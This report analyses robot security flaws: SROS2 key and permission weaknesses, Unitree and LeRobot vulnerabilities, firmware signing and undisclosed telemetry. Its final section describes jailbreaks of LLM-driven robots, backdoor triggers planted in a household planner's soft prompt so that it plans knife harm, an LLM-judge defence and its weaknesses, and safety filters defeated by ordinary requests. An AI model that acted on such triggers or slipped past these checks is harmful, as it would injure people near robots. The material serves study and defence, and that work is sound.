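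| Flaw | What a hostile robot can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old permission files stay valid | Load an earlier file to regain rights that the owner has withdrawn | Revoke old files |
| Permissions load only at start-up | Refuse to restart and so keep its old rights | Make robots leave and rejoin after each change |
| The outer layer of messages is unencrypted | See which robots exchange which topics | Change the default setting |
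| Sample permission files list too much | Read other robots' permissions in its own file | Give each robot only its own permissions |

In a simulated airport, a hostile cleaning robot kept its access to the automatic doors in every zone it had cleaned, and could close them on other robots. In a physical test with three small wheeled robots, forged position messages made the targeted robot crash into walls and other robots. When the researchers turned on its obstacle avoidance, the robot stopped moving instead.

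These flaws let a hostile robot regain only rights that it once had, and an outsider without a certificate still can't send commands. Deng and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that an attacker can use the flaws to "totally invalidate" SROS2's protection. But robots in a shared fleet change tasks often, so a hostile one could regain many rights. The maintainers of ROS 2 responded with instructions for revoking old certificates by hand, which help only owners who remember to follow them.

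### What stolen keys allow

SROS2 stores its keys, certificates and permission files in a folder called a keystore. Sakib and colleagues modified the SROS2 tools to secretly send them a copy of every new keystore. They tested the modified tools on the QCar2, a self-driving research vehicle, with SROS2 turned on.

The attackers' computer couldn't list the vehicle's topics without the keys. Once it had them, it joined the network as a legitimate member and published forged messages 60 times a second, which drowned out the real ones. Forged motor commands made the vehicle brake for no reason or accelerate until it crashed. In another test, the attackers falsely reported to the vehicle that a nearby stop sign was 5 metres away, and the vehicle failed to stop for it.

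The encryption worked correctly. SROS2 can confirm that a message's sender has the right key, but not that the sender is the key's rightful owner. The attack required the victim to install tools from an untrustworthy distributor. The stolen keys went to a computer on the vehicle's private network, so the test doesn't show that they could have been sent out over the internet.

Sakib and colleagues suggest that programs should check whether incoming data are physically plausible. This would catch an impossible speed, but not a false report that a stop sign is 5 metres away, because that distance is plausible. To detect the false report, the vehicle would have to notice that the sign's reported position had suddenly jumped backwards. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS2 has a related limit. It protects messages only after they enter the system and can't establish whether a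 sensor's data match the real world.

*Announcing REP-2015* describes an addition to ROS 2 that lets robots store private keys in a hardware security module, a chip designed to keep keys secret, instead of in ordinary files. This makes it harder to copy a key from a robot, but tampered set-up tools could still copy the key before it is stored unless the chip itself generates it.

The certificate authority's private key needs the most protection because a thief could use it to create new identities and permissions. According to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, the authority's certificate is valid for ten years, so a stolen key could remain useful for years. The owner should keep the key off the robots.

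The computers that control robots need protection too. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes attacks in which testers hijacked two robots through their control stations, even though a dedicated security product had blocked direct attacks on the robots.

### From an open network to root access on the Go2

CVE-2026-27509, a flaw in the Unitree Go2, shows what can happen when DDS has no protection. Go2 owners can build simple programs from ready-made blocks in the phone app and assign them to buttons on the controller. A program on the robot receives this code as a DDS message, saves it and later runs it.

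The receiving program didn't check who had sent the message, so an attacker on the same network could join the robot's DDS system and send Python code. The robot saved the code and ran it with root access when someone pressed the assigned buttons.

The button press is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because the attacker can leave and wait for the owner to press the buttons. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) explains that the button press also makes the attack persistent, since the code stays on the robot.

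Unitree left DDS open, provided a function that runs whatever code it receives, and gave that function root access. These decisions were much more dangerous together than separately. If the code had run under a restricted account, an attacker would have had much less control over the computer, but might still have been able to move the robot. Authentication would have stopped the attacker's message from reaching the function.

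In firmware version 1.1.11, Unitree hid the relevant DDS topics on the ordinary Go2, which stopped the original exploit from working there. But the vulnerable program still ran unchecked code as root. On the day they learned of the change, Laflamme and a fellow researcher found another way to reach that program, by altering the action blocks stored in the phone app.

### Should a research robot stay open?

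Unitree also sells the Go2 in an EDU edition for research and teaching, and version 1.1.11 left the DDS topics accessible on that edition. Laflamme expects that Unitree will probably not fix the flaw there because of "the nature and requirements of that offering", though this could change. He doesn't explain those requirements, but they probably include access to DDS, since researchers buy this edition to run their own software on it and that software communicates with the robot through DDS.

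There is a reasonable case for leaving the robot open. A student can connect a laptop and start working without first learning to manage certificates. The buyer may have paid for root access, and a laboratory can put the robot on a separate network.

But laboratories don't always do this. Researchers have found ROS robots on the open internet, and a university's Wi-Fi may have thousands of users. The owner can have full control of the robot without everyone else on the network having it too. Unitree could ship the EDU edition with DDS available only through a cable, and let each laboratory act as its own certificate authority before enabling DDS over Wi-Fi. Set-up would be somewhat less convenient, but researchers could still program the robot as fully as before.

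Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, show that owners can add much of this protection themselves. They put a small computer between a Go2 Pro and the outside network, gave the robot a private Wi-Fi network and required SROS2 credentials for commands. An attacker's computer on the outside network repeatedly tried to send movement commands, but the robot didn't move until an authorised computer sent one.

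The test didn't cover stolen credentials or an attacker who had joined the private network. All the authorised programs also shared one set of credentials, so an attacker who took over one could probably act as any of them. The setup is still a large improvement on an open robot, but it took specialists to build, and they had to compile the Wi-Fi adapter's driver by hand.

### MQTT without encryption and Bluetooth without pairing

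MQTT has no encryption of its own and relies on TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. Hookii had turned TLS off on its lawnmowers, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded 8,472 readable packets from one mower in a single session.

An unencrypted MQTT connection exposes the mower's position and normally its login too. Every Hookii mower used the same login, so an eavesdropper on one owner's Wi-Fi could probably have learned the login for the whole fleet without touching a mower. The researchers didn't test this attack, because they took the login from the mower's storage instead.

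TLS would protect the connection between the mower and the broker, but the broker decrypts every message before passing it on, so someone who controls the broker can still read and forge commands. For dangerous commands, such as starting the blades, the owner's phone should add an authentication code that the mower checks and the broker can't produce.

Encrypted traffic can still leak information through its headers, message lengths and timing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study in which eavesdroppers inferred people's activities from the unencrypted headers of a robot vacuum's traffic. Deng and colleagues noticed a similar leak in ROS 2, which sends each recipient a separate copy of a message. Because the copies have similar lengths and leave at almost the same moment, an eavesdropper can guess which recipients are receiving the same topic.

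Bluetooth Low Energy offers optional pairing, in which two devices agree on keys and then encrypt their connection. Neither the Hypershell exoskeleton nor the HOBOT window cleaner required it. Requiring pairing may not be enough, because its most basic form needs no code or button press and lets a stranger's phone pair as easily as the owner's.

### Replaying a command to a window cleaner

The HOBOT S7 Pro uses its own command format over Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues worked out this format from the phone app and confirmed 16 commands, including movement, spraying water and a factory reset. Each message ends with a one-byte XOR checksum, which anyone can calculate.

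The format has no counter, timestamp or other value that changes from one message to the next. Suppose the owner taps "move left" and a neighbour records the radio signal. If the neighbour sends the same signal an hour later, its format and checksum are still correct, so the robot moves left. The neighbour doesn't need to understand the message or know any secret. The robot can't just ignore repeated messages, because an owner who taps "move left" twice also sends the same message twice.

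In tests, the HOBOT carried out identical commands repeatedly. The researchers don't describe recording messages from a real owner's phone, but a recording would contain the same data as the messages they sent.

A counter lets the robot distinguish a second tap on the phone from a replayed message, but only if an attacker can't change the counter. Suppose the phone and the robot share a secret key. The phone gives each message a number and uses the key to calculate an authentication code from both the command and the number.

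1. The phone sends "move left", the number 41 and the code. The robot checks the code, moves left and remembers 41.
2. The neighbour replays the message. The code is correct, but 41 is not higher than 41, so the robot ignores it.
3. The neighbour changes the number to 42. The code no longer matches, and the neighbour can't calculate a new one without the key.
4. The owner taps "move left" again. The phone sends the number 42 with a new code, and the robot moves.

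If message 42 gets lost, the robot can still accept 43, because it requires only a higher number. Both the counter and the code are necessary:

| What the message includes | Can an attacker forge a new command? | Can an attacker repeat an old one? |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum only, as on the HOBOT | Yes | Yes |
| Checksum and counter | Yes | Yes, after raising the counter and recalculating the checksum |
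| Authentication code only | No | Yes |
| Authentication code and counter | No | No |

Because the HOBOT also accepts forged commands, adding a counter alone would achieve almost nothing.

The counter must be large enough not to run out. At ten commands a second, a one-byte counter returns to zero after 26 seconds, while a four-byte counter lasts more than 13 years. The robot must also store the last number where it will survive a power loss, or it will accept old messages again after a restart.

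A nonce, a number used only once, avoids the need for this permanent memory. The robot sends the phone a new random number, and the phone includes it when calculating the authentication code. An old recording contains the wrong nonce, so the robot rejects it. Requesting a nonce for every command would add a round trip each time, so a sensible design uses one nonce at the start of each connection and a counter after that.

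A counter doesn't stop an attacker from delaying a message. The attacker can record "move left" while jamming the robot's reception, so the robot never receives the original. If the owner sends nothing else, the attacker can deliver the recording minutes later, and the robot will accept it because its code is valid and its number is unused. To prevent this, the robot also needs to reject old messages, using a clock or a nonce that expires after a second or two.

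Old permission files in SROS2 cause a problem similar to replayed commands, because their signatures are genuine and a robot can reuse them.

### Is encryption too slow for real-time control?

Developers often cite delay as a reason to leave robot messages unprotected. Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018) described balancing performance and security in ROS 2 as difficult. The developer of *RoboShield*, a network monitoring tool, writes on a ROS forum that the overhead of SROS2's cryptography "can mess with tight real-time loops".

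Recent measurements indicate that DDS Security adds little delay to commands sent over Wi-Fi. Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, measured DDS messages between two desktop computers. Turning on DDS Security increased the average delay from about 1.9 to 2.1 milliseconds for 32-byte messages, and from about 3.5 to 4.0 milliseconds for 8,192-byte ones. The system was for hospitals, but robots also send messages of these sizes.

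An extra half millisecond is at most 1% of the delay that Sabouri considers acceptable for ordinary handheld control. The fastest balance loops have only 1 millisecond per cycle, but the Wi-Fi link was too slow for them even without encryption, so their timing doesn't justify leaving the link unprotected.

The argument is stronger for messages inside the robot, where the normal delay is much shorter. Gambo and colleagues found that security noticeably slowed small messages over a cable, although sending them in batches recovered most of the lost capacity. Urgent commands can't always be held until a batch is full.

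Still, robot developers already accept some extra delay for convenience. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports measurements in which small messages took up to 50% longer to send through ROS 2 than directly through DDS.

Average delays can hide a single message that arrives too late, which is the problem that matters most to a control engineer. In Gambo and colleagues' tests, the longest delays and the variation in delay were similar with and without security. That is encouraging, but the tests ran on a desktop computer, which has more processing power to spare than many robots. Mejía and colleagues used a real robot with a small onboard computer. With their protection on, its average processor load rose from 31% to 40% and its peak load from 65% to 89%, which leaves little room for other work. Some of the increase may come from the rest of their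 security set-up, and they didn't measure the delay of individual commands. They also say the system isn't meant for strict real-time use.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant increase in processor load from SROS2 on their small wheeled robots. Their own proposed defence had much higher overhead, adding about 4 milliseconds to each message and raising processor load from 43% to 63% in a navigation task. The overhead therefore depends a lot on the type of cryptography, and poor performance in one scheme is weak evidence about another.

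In *Expose secure communication only with specified entities*, Tomoya asks for a compromise in which messages within the robot's own computer stay unprotected and only those to outside devices use SROS2. This is sensible for the fastest control loops if outsiders can't reach them, but an attacker who takes over one minor program can then forge messages to all the others. Control messages can also carry an authentication code without encryption, because the robot must always verify a command to bend a knee but rarely needs to keep it secret.

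Setting up the keys is probably a bigger obstacle than delay. RoboShield's developer, a robotics student, calls creating certificates for every program on a fleet of robots "painful", and Sakib and colleagues list complexity among the reasons developers avoid SROS2. RoboShield instead checks each message's sender identifier against a list, which takes about 1.4 microseconds on a desktop-class processor. But the identifier isn't secret, so an attacker who overhears one may be able to copy it. A manufacturer could spare its customers most of the certificate work by creating each robot's keys in the factory and including a simple way to authorise new devices.

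## Unsafe input handling, firmware updates and undocumented access

An encrypted message from an authenticated sender can still give an attacker control of a robot if the program that reads it handles it unsafely. That program may also have arrived in an update that nobody checked, or it may allow access that the manufacturer never disclosed to the owner.

### When data become instructions

Input-handling errors let outsiders change what a program does by sending it unexpected data. In command injection, the operating system runs part of the input as a command. This is the error in Universal Robots' PolyScope, and the UniPwn exploit also included an injection step. In path traversal, a program uses outside text to locate a file, and references to parent folders in that text lead the program out of its intended folder.

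Memory errors occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, as in a buffer overflow. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes make the processor run other code. Unsafe deserialisation concerns data that a program has packed into bytes for storage or sending. The receiver has to rebuild the original objects, which is dangerous if the format lets the sender specify code to run along the way. (Manipulated prompts can also turn data into instructions for an AI model, but they need different defences.)

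One type of error can make another exploitable. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes two flaws that Laflamme found in the research edition of the G1 humanoid. The path traversal flaw (CVE-2026-76639) alone could give an attacker on the network root access. It also exposed information that Laflamme needed to exploit the other flaw, a buffer overflow in the robot's Bluetooth software (CVE-2026-76640). He reproduced the flaws on four robots. Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems by early September, but had not said which public firmware versions contained them.

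Some input-handling errors could affect a motor without the attacker running any code. The same byte can mean −1 or 255, depending on whether the program treats it as a signed number. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a conversion between signed and unsigned values in the Hypershell exoskeleton's app and thought it might reverse a motor setting. They found it by reading code and had no working exploit, so the effect is unconfirmed.

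### LeRobot and the message that ran as a program

LeRobot is an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face for training robots and running AI models on them. The model that chooses a robot's movements, called a policy, often needs a bigger graphics processor than the robot can carry, so LeRobot can run it on another computer. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, a client program sends observations such as camera images to a policy server, which returns a batch of movements, 50 by default. The robot carries these out while the server works on the next batch.

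Both programs exchanged data in pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle message lists steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function. If an attacker's message calls the operating system, the receiving computer runs the attacker's command when it loads the message. The server checked that it had received the right type of object, but according to *CVE-2026-25874*, an analysis by the security company SecureLayer7, it did so only after loading the message, when the command had already run.

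The connection had no authentication or encryption, so anyone who could reach the server could send such a message. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official CVE record, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. An attacker who controlled the server could also run code on the computer connected to the robot.

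An attacker who only wants to move an arm may not need that second step, because the robot's computer already accepts movement instructions from the server. SecureLayer7's demonstration ran a command on the server but did not move a robot, so the physical effect is an inference, though it requires few further assumptions.

Nobody seems to have counted the exposed servers. SecureLayer7 suggests that some cloud users exposed theirs unknowingly because the service was open by default. That is doubtful for anyone who copied the examples in Hugging Face's guide, in which the server accepts connections only from its own computer. But the guide also describes connecting over a network, which is necessary when a robot uses another computer's graphics processor.

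Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, but a hijacked robot with a valid login could still have sent a malicious message. The fix therefore replaces pickle with two formats that can't contain instructions, safetensors for arrays of numbers and JSON for everything else. Each message also has a type label, which the receiver checks against the type it expects. SecureLayer7 says this check alone would have stopped the attack, but that seems wrong because an attacker could put the expected label on a malicious message.

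SecureLayer7's description of the repair doesn't mention a login or encryption. If LeRobot has added neither, anyone who can reach the server may still be able to send it false observations, and someone who can impersonate the server could send the robot false movement commands.

### Which LeRobot release contains the fix?

Version 0.6.0 of LeRobot is probably the first fixed release, although the public records don't quite confirm it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one researcher told the team about the flaw in December 2025 and that the team acknowledged it in January. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found it independently, and the CVE record appeared on 23 April 2026. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* said the fix would come in 0.6.0. By 2 June the fix was in the project's public code but not in a stable release, according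 to Tech Times (2026).

Hugging Face released 0.6.0 on 7 July. Its announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), describes the new features at length but doesn't mention the flaw. On 16 July, OSV's entry on the flaw (2026), in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version. This doesn't confirm that 0.6.0 fixed the flaw, because OSV generates the entry from the CVE record, which VulnCheck had last updated two weeks before 0.6.0 came out. Users who need certainty can check whether their copy of the server still loads pickle data.

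Steven Palma, who leads LeRobot's development, told the researcher who reported the flaw in December that LeRobot had been "primarily a research and prototyping tool", so security in deployment had not been a strong focus. That reasonably explains a missing login in an early version, but it is a weaker excuse for using pickle, because Hugging Face had created safetensors to avoid pickle's dangers in AI model files. The developers had also added comments that made a code-checking tool ignore the lines that loaded pickle data, so someone had probably seen the warning and decided that the network was safe enough.

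### How a robot can recognise genuine firmware

An attacker who can replace a robot's firmware can run their own code on it without exploiting an input-handling error. The usual defence is a chain of trust, in which each program checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next one before running it.

1. When the robot starts, a small program that nobody can change after manufacture checks the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system.
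2. The boot loader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the robot's own programs, including the one that installs updates.
4. The update program checks each new firmware package before installing it.

The first three steps are called secure boot. If a robot checks updates but has no secure boot, someone with physical access can bypass the update program and write altered software directly to its storage. Huang and colleagues reported that this was possible through the Go2's USB port. A robot with secure boot but no check on updates might install a forged package and then fail to start. This is safer than running the package, but the robot remains unusable unless it keeps a working copy of the old firmware.

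The robot also has to reject old packages. Last year's firmware still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it to bring back a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. A stored minimum version number prevents this. Motor controllers run their own firmware, so the chain should extend to them too.

Manufacturers sometimes use other protections in place of a signature:

| Protection | Does it detect accidental damage? | Does it stop forged firmware? |
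|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Usually | No, because anyone can calculate a new one |
| Encrypted download | Yes, during the download | Only on that route |
| Encryption with a key stored in every robot | Not always | No, once an attacker has extracted the key |
| Manufacturer's signature | Yes | Yes, if the robot checks it and the private key stays secret |

The Hypershell exoskeleton's firmware updates were unsigned and had only a 16-bit checksum. The checksum is a reasonable way to catch radio interference, since random damage has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of going unnoticed, but an attacker can recompute it for altered firmware. Anyone could also download the firmware from Hypershell's server, which gave attackers a convenient file to alter. Public downloads would have been fairly harmless if the updates had been signed.

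The HOBOT window cleaner's firmware updates were vulnerable in two ways. Its Bluetooth update service accepted data from anyone without checking a signature, and the official firmware was sent over the internet unencrypted, so someone intercepting it could have replaced the file. A signature check on the robot would have protected against both problems, whereas encrypting the download would have fixed only the second. Some doubt remains about whether the robot would have run altered firmware, because the researchers sent only harmless test data and a chip can also check a signature after the transfer or at the next start.

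Unitree encrypted its updates, but attackers could obtain the key material. According to NVD, this appeared to affect all of the company's current products as of 26 February 2026. Encryption hides the firmware from competitors, but it was the wrong main protection here. When the same key encrypts and decrypts, any robot that can decrypt an update also contains what an attacker needs to forge one.

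If a robot accepts only software signed by its manufacturer, owners can't install their own software or get new updates after the manufacturer closes down. Manufacturers could let owners add a second public key after pressing a button inside the case, which would suit research robots especially well.

### The Go1's remote-access tunnel

A signature proves that firmware came from the manufacturer, but not that the owner would approve of everything in it. Unitree's Go1, an older four-legged robot, included CloudSail, a remote-access service made by another Chinese company, Zhexi Technology. SecurityWeek notes that CloudSail's normal purpose is legitimate remote management.

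The service started when the robot did and opened a tunnel, an outgoing connection that let someone elsewhere reach the robot through the owner's router. Anyone with the right management key could control the robot. *CVE-2025-2894*, the disclosure by AHA!, the hacker group that assigned the CVE number, reports that the tunnel also exposed the network the robot was connected to. Unitree had not documented the service or asked owners to opt in or out.

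The tunnel required a key, so it was not a case of missing authentication. The severity formula counts that key as a significant obstacle, which helps explain the medium score of 6.6 in OpenCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025). But anyone who obtained the key no longer faced that obstacle, and the robot's owner could not control who obtained it.

AHA! says Unitree cancelled the key two days after receiving the report, but heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* notes that a researcher had publicly drawn attention to the problem in December 2023, more than a year earlier. According to Unitree's account, relayed by GMT8 Press, the company changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut down the tunnel service five days later.

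Unitree called the problem a security vulnerability and blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the key. According to *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025)|Axios, the company also said that newer models were unaffected and that such services were a "common feature among many robots on the market". The theft explains how outsiders got in, but not why Unitree hadn't told its customers about the tunnel. Even if many robots have such a service, their owners need to know about it.

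### Backdoor, forgotten tool or undisclosed feature?

"Backdoor" can mean any hidden access, or only access that someone hid on purpose. The CVE record uses the word for the Go1 tunnel because of what the tunnel allowed, and classifies the flaw as hidden functionality (CWE-912), a category that does not depend on motive. Accusing a company of planting a backdoor uses the narrower meaning, so it also requires evidence of intent.

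| Label | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, in the narrow sense | Access that someone deliberately hid in order to get around the owner's control | Signs of intent, such as internal documents, code that conceals the access, or records of covert use |
| Forgotten support tool | Access for development or repair that the manufacturer meant to remove | Records of its original purpose, and no sign that the manufacturer kept using it |
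| Undisclosed feature | A function that the manufacturer knowingly ships without telling owners | The function on ordinary units, proof that the manufacturer knew, and no mention in the documentation |

The Go1 tunnel was at least an undisclosed feature. It ran on robots that customers had bought, and the documentation didn't mention it. Unitree defended such services as common, which suggests that the company had installed the tunnel knowingly and had not forgotten it, though it may well have forgotten how much access the key gave.

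John Moolenaar, a US congressman, went further and called the tunnel "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security", according to Axios. Someone almost certainly installed it intentionally, since a service that starts automatically has to be set up. But the published evidence doesn't establish an intention to spy. Zhexi's connection logs might, if they showed who had used the tunnel and for what.

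Andreas Makris, who investigated the Go1 with Kevin Finisterre, later asked whether Unitree was introducing vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development. "Both answers are equally bad," he told IEEE Spectrum. That is about right for an owner whose robot is open to strangers today, but deliberate vulnerabilities are worse in the long run. A careless company can improve once someone shows it the problem, while a company that wanted secret access would have a reason to hide it better.

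### The G1's telemetry

Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree's G1 humanoid kept lasting connections to outside servers and reported that it sent them audio, visual, spatial and motor data without notifying the owner or getting explicit consent. Ammon News ran an article headlined *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*.

Telemetry sends data out, whereas the Go1 tunnel let people access the robot remotely. A lasting connection can also carry commands to the robot, but showing that it does requires separate evidence. Unitree had disclosed some kind of connection by advertising continuous over-the-air software updates, but according to Mayoral-Vilches, it did not disclose what else the robot sent.

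"Undisclosed feature" is therefore the best-supported label for this as well. The report's chapter headings go further and describe humanoids as Trojan horses and an "espionage platform". Network recordings can show that data leave a robot and where they go, but not what the recipient does with them. Manufacturers also have ordinary uses for motor temperatures and battery readings. It is much harder to think of a maintenance reason for sending audio from someone's home, so Unitree should have to explain why the robot does this. An independent team should repeat the measurements because Mayoral-Vilches's employer, Alias Robotics, has a commercial interest.

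In a statement on 29 September 2025, Unitree acknowledged that users had found security vulnerabilities. Tiger Brokers' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the company had completed most of the fixes and would release updates. But telemetry isn't necessarily a bug, so fixing every vulnerability might not stop a robot from sending the same data. To settle the matter, Unitree would have to publish a list of what the G1 sends, to whom and why, and give owners a switch that turns off any transmissions the robot doesn't need. Outsiders could then use the switch and record the robot's traffic to check whether those transmissions stop.

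## Weaknesses in the AI model and the safety filter

A robot can do harm even when its firmware is genuine, its keys are secret and all its users are authorized. The AI model that plans its actions might accept an instruction it should have refused, or the program meant to prevent collisions might fail. Whether such a flaw counts as a vulnerability in the software sense depends partly on whether anyone can locate it, reproduce it, patch it and assign it an identifier.

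There are four main ways to get an unsafe action out of a robot without breaking into it:

- **Manipulated instructions** are words chosen to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse, or obey an outsider. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that an automated attack succeeded every time on three systems, including the Unitree Go2.
- **Misleading images** change what the model sees. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes attacks on self-driving cars and drones that use written text in the surroundings, which the model reads as an order. The attacker needs no digital access to the machine.
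- **Planted triggers** are signals that a model has secretly learned to react to. The model behaves normally until the signal appears. According to *StepTrigger* (2026), the signal can be a word, an object, a scene, the robot's own earlier actions or the pressure of its feet on the ground.
- **Flaws in safety filters** concern the program between the controller and the motors that corrects dangerous movements. The filter is usually conventional mathematics and not an AI model, but it may be the last check on a model's bad decision.

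### A trigger hidden in a kitchen robot's planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants triggers in a planner for household robots, and it also presents a possible defence.

The planner is a large language model that turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. A general-purpose model has little information about a particular robot's job, so developers can adapt it with a soft prompt, a small block of numbers that is added to every request and influences the answer. The model itself stays on a central server and doesn't change.

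The attacker in this study either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or trains it, but can't alter the server or the robot's hardware. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this realistic because many robot companies use models trained by someone else.

Training normally reduces the difference between the model's plans and the correct ones. Here it reduced the sum of two errors:

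error on ordinary requests, compared with the correct plan + error on requests containing a trigger, compared with a harmful plan

The first part keeps the robot useful, which also hides the second.

The attack worked on all seven models tested, the largest of which had about 8 billion parameters. On requests containing a trigger, the models scored between 97.3% and 100% for producing the harmful plan, and on ordinary requests they scored at least 99.4% for avoiding harmful steps. The first score gives partial credit for plans with only some of the harmful plan's three steps, two of which, finding a knife and picking it up, are harmless on their own. But even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

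In a further test, the researchers planted 10 or 20 triggers in one model. When they chose the triggers by hand, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. A tester typing random words would probably have noticed this. Choosing the triggers with an optimisation method cut that rate to 2.5% or less, and the least reliable trigger still worked 97.5% of the time.

Al Nahian and colleagues say the attack has almost no effect on normal operation, which is true on average. In a household simulator, the five models they compared did slightly better at six ordinary tasks after the attack than before. Results on individual tasks varied much more, and one model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%. An owner could notice such a change only by comparing the robot with a clean copy.

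The researchers also had a real robot arm carry out a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but not how often it would. They tested no proprietary models and no industrial or medical tasks.

### A second model as judge

The group's defence is to have another language model check the plan. This is difficult, according to *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), because a home contains many objects irrelevant to the plan and the harmful steps may be far apart. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other chores and then serve coffee in that cup.

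PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. It then judges one step at a time and keeps a record of how each step has changed the remaining objects, so the record still includes the bleach when a later step involves the coffee. If PROTEA finds a harmful step, the robot stops.

To test this, the researchers took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they had written. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models acted as judges, first reading each plan all at once and then using PROTEA. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught.

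| Judge | Precision, whole plan at once | Recall, whole plan at once | Result with PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | Precision 68.9%, recall 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | Precision 80.7%, recall 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | Precision 75.4%, recall 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | Higher recall |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | Higher recall |
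| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | Higher recall |

PROTEA helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones worse. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were false rose from about 7% to 31%. Judging each step separately made the strong models oversensitive, and they flagged a robot for merely approaching a bin. Altaweel and colleagues recommend either method for strong models, but their own figures favour reading the whole plan at once. All six judges are small or old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model might do better with both methods.

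False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the owner gets about 500 false alarms for each correct one, and will probably turn the judge off.

DeGeurin (2026) reported in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that the defence could catch an attack like the planted trigger. It would probably catch a plan that openly includes cutting a hand. But Altaweel and colleagues tested it on plans they had altered themselves, not on the output of the compromised planner. They also assume that the judge is trustworthy. A robot company that buys its planner and judge from the same supplier might get a trigger in both.

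### How a safety filter can fail

*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that seven filters that check the movements of humanoid robots can fail even when nobody has tampered with them. Such filters might seem a more reliable defence because they don't need to understand plans.

At each moment, the filter receives the movement that the controller wants and looks for the most similar movement that obeys a safety rule. The rule uses a danger index, which in a simple form is:

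φ = *d*ₘᵢₙ − *d* − *k* · *v*

Here *d* is the robot's distance from an obstacle, *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest distance allowed, *v* is the speed at which the robot is moving away (negative if it is approaching) and *k* is a constant. The index is positive when the robot is too close or approaching too fast. One common type of filter then requires the index to fall at a fixed rate, η. If *a* is the robot's acceleration away from the obstacle, this means:

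*v* + *k* · *a* ≥ η

Braking lowers the index, so the filter can meet its requirement while the robot is still getting closer. Suppose an arm is 2.5 cm from a shelf and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, *k* is 0.1 seconds, and the arm can brake at no more than 8 m/s². The outcome depends on the choice of η:

| η | Braking needed at the start | Distance covered before the arm turns back | Outcome |
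|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 6 m/s² | 3.2 cm | The arm hits the shelf |
| 0.3 m/s | 8 m/s² | 2.1 cm | The arm stops just in time |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 m/s² | None, because no permitted movement exists | The filter has no valid answer |

Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of their simulated collisions, which disappeared as they raised η and then came back. At the high setting, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, which couldn't move away as quickly. The right setting therefore depends on the robot's posture and surroundings, but the filter uses one setting throughout. It also checks only the next moment, so a movement that is safe now can lead to a position with no safe way out.

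An attacker can exploit this with ordinary requests. Suppose a hospital robot is about to deliver medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water first. Both tasks are safe on their own, but fetching the water could leave the arm in a posture from which the delivery ends in a collision. The visitor needs only normal access to the robot, but the study assumes that the attacker knows the filter, its settings, the position of every obstacle and the robot's next task.

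All seven filters failed in simulation, and one attack on each also worked on a real Unitree G1. In the simulations, the researchers chose the obstacle's position to produce a failure, so the result shows that such failures exist but not that they are likely. The reported overlap between robot and obstacle in these collisions is less than 0.05 cm. The unit may be a mistake for metres, because such slight contact would be hard to reproduce on a real robot.

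The researchers also built a search tool, SIREN, and ran it on scenes they already knew to be vulnerable. It found 3,277 successful attacks, compared with 1,760 for a random search with the same number of trials. The paper reports these results carelessly. According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many, but the ratio is 1.86. The number of scenes is 35 in the text but 40 in the table of results, and 40 fits the reported success rates of 65.5% and 35.2%. The totals may also include cases in which the robot got stuck without hitting anything.

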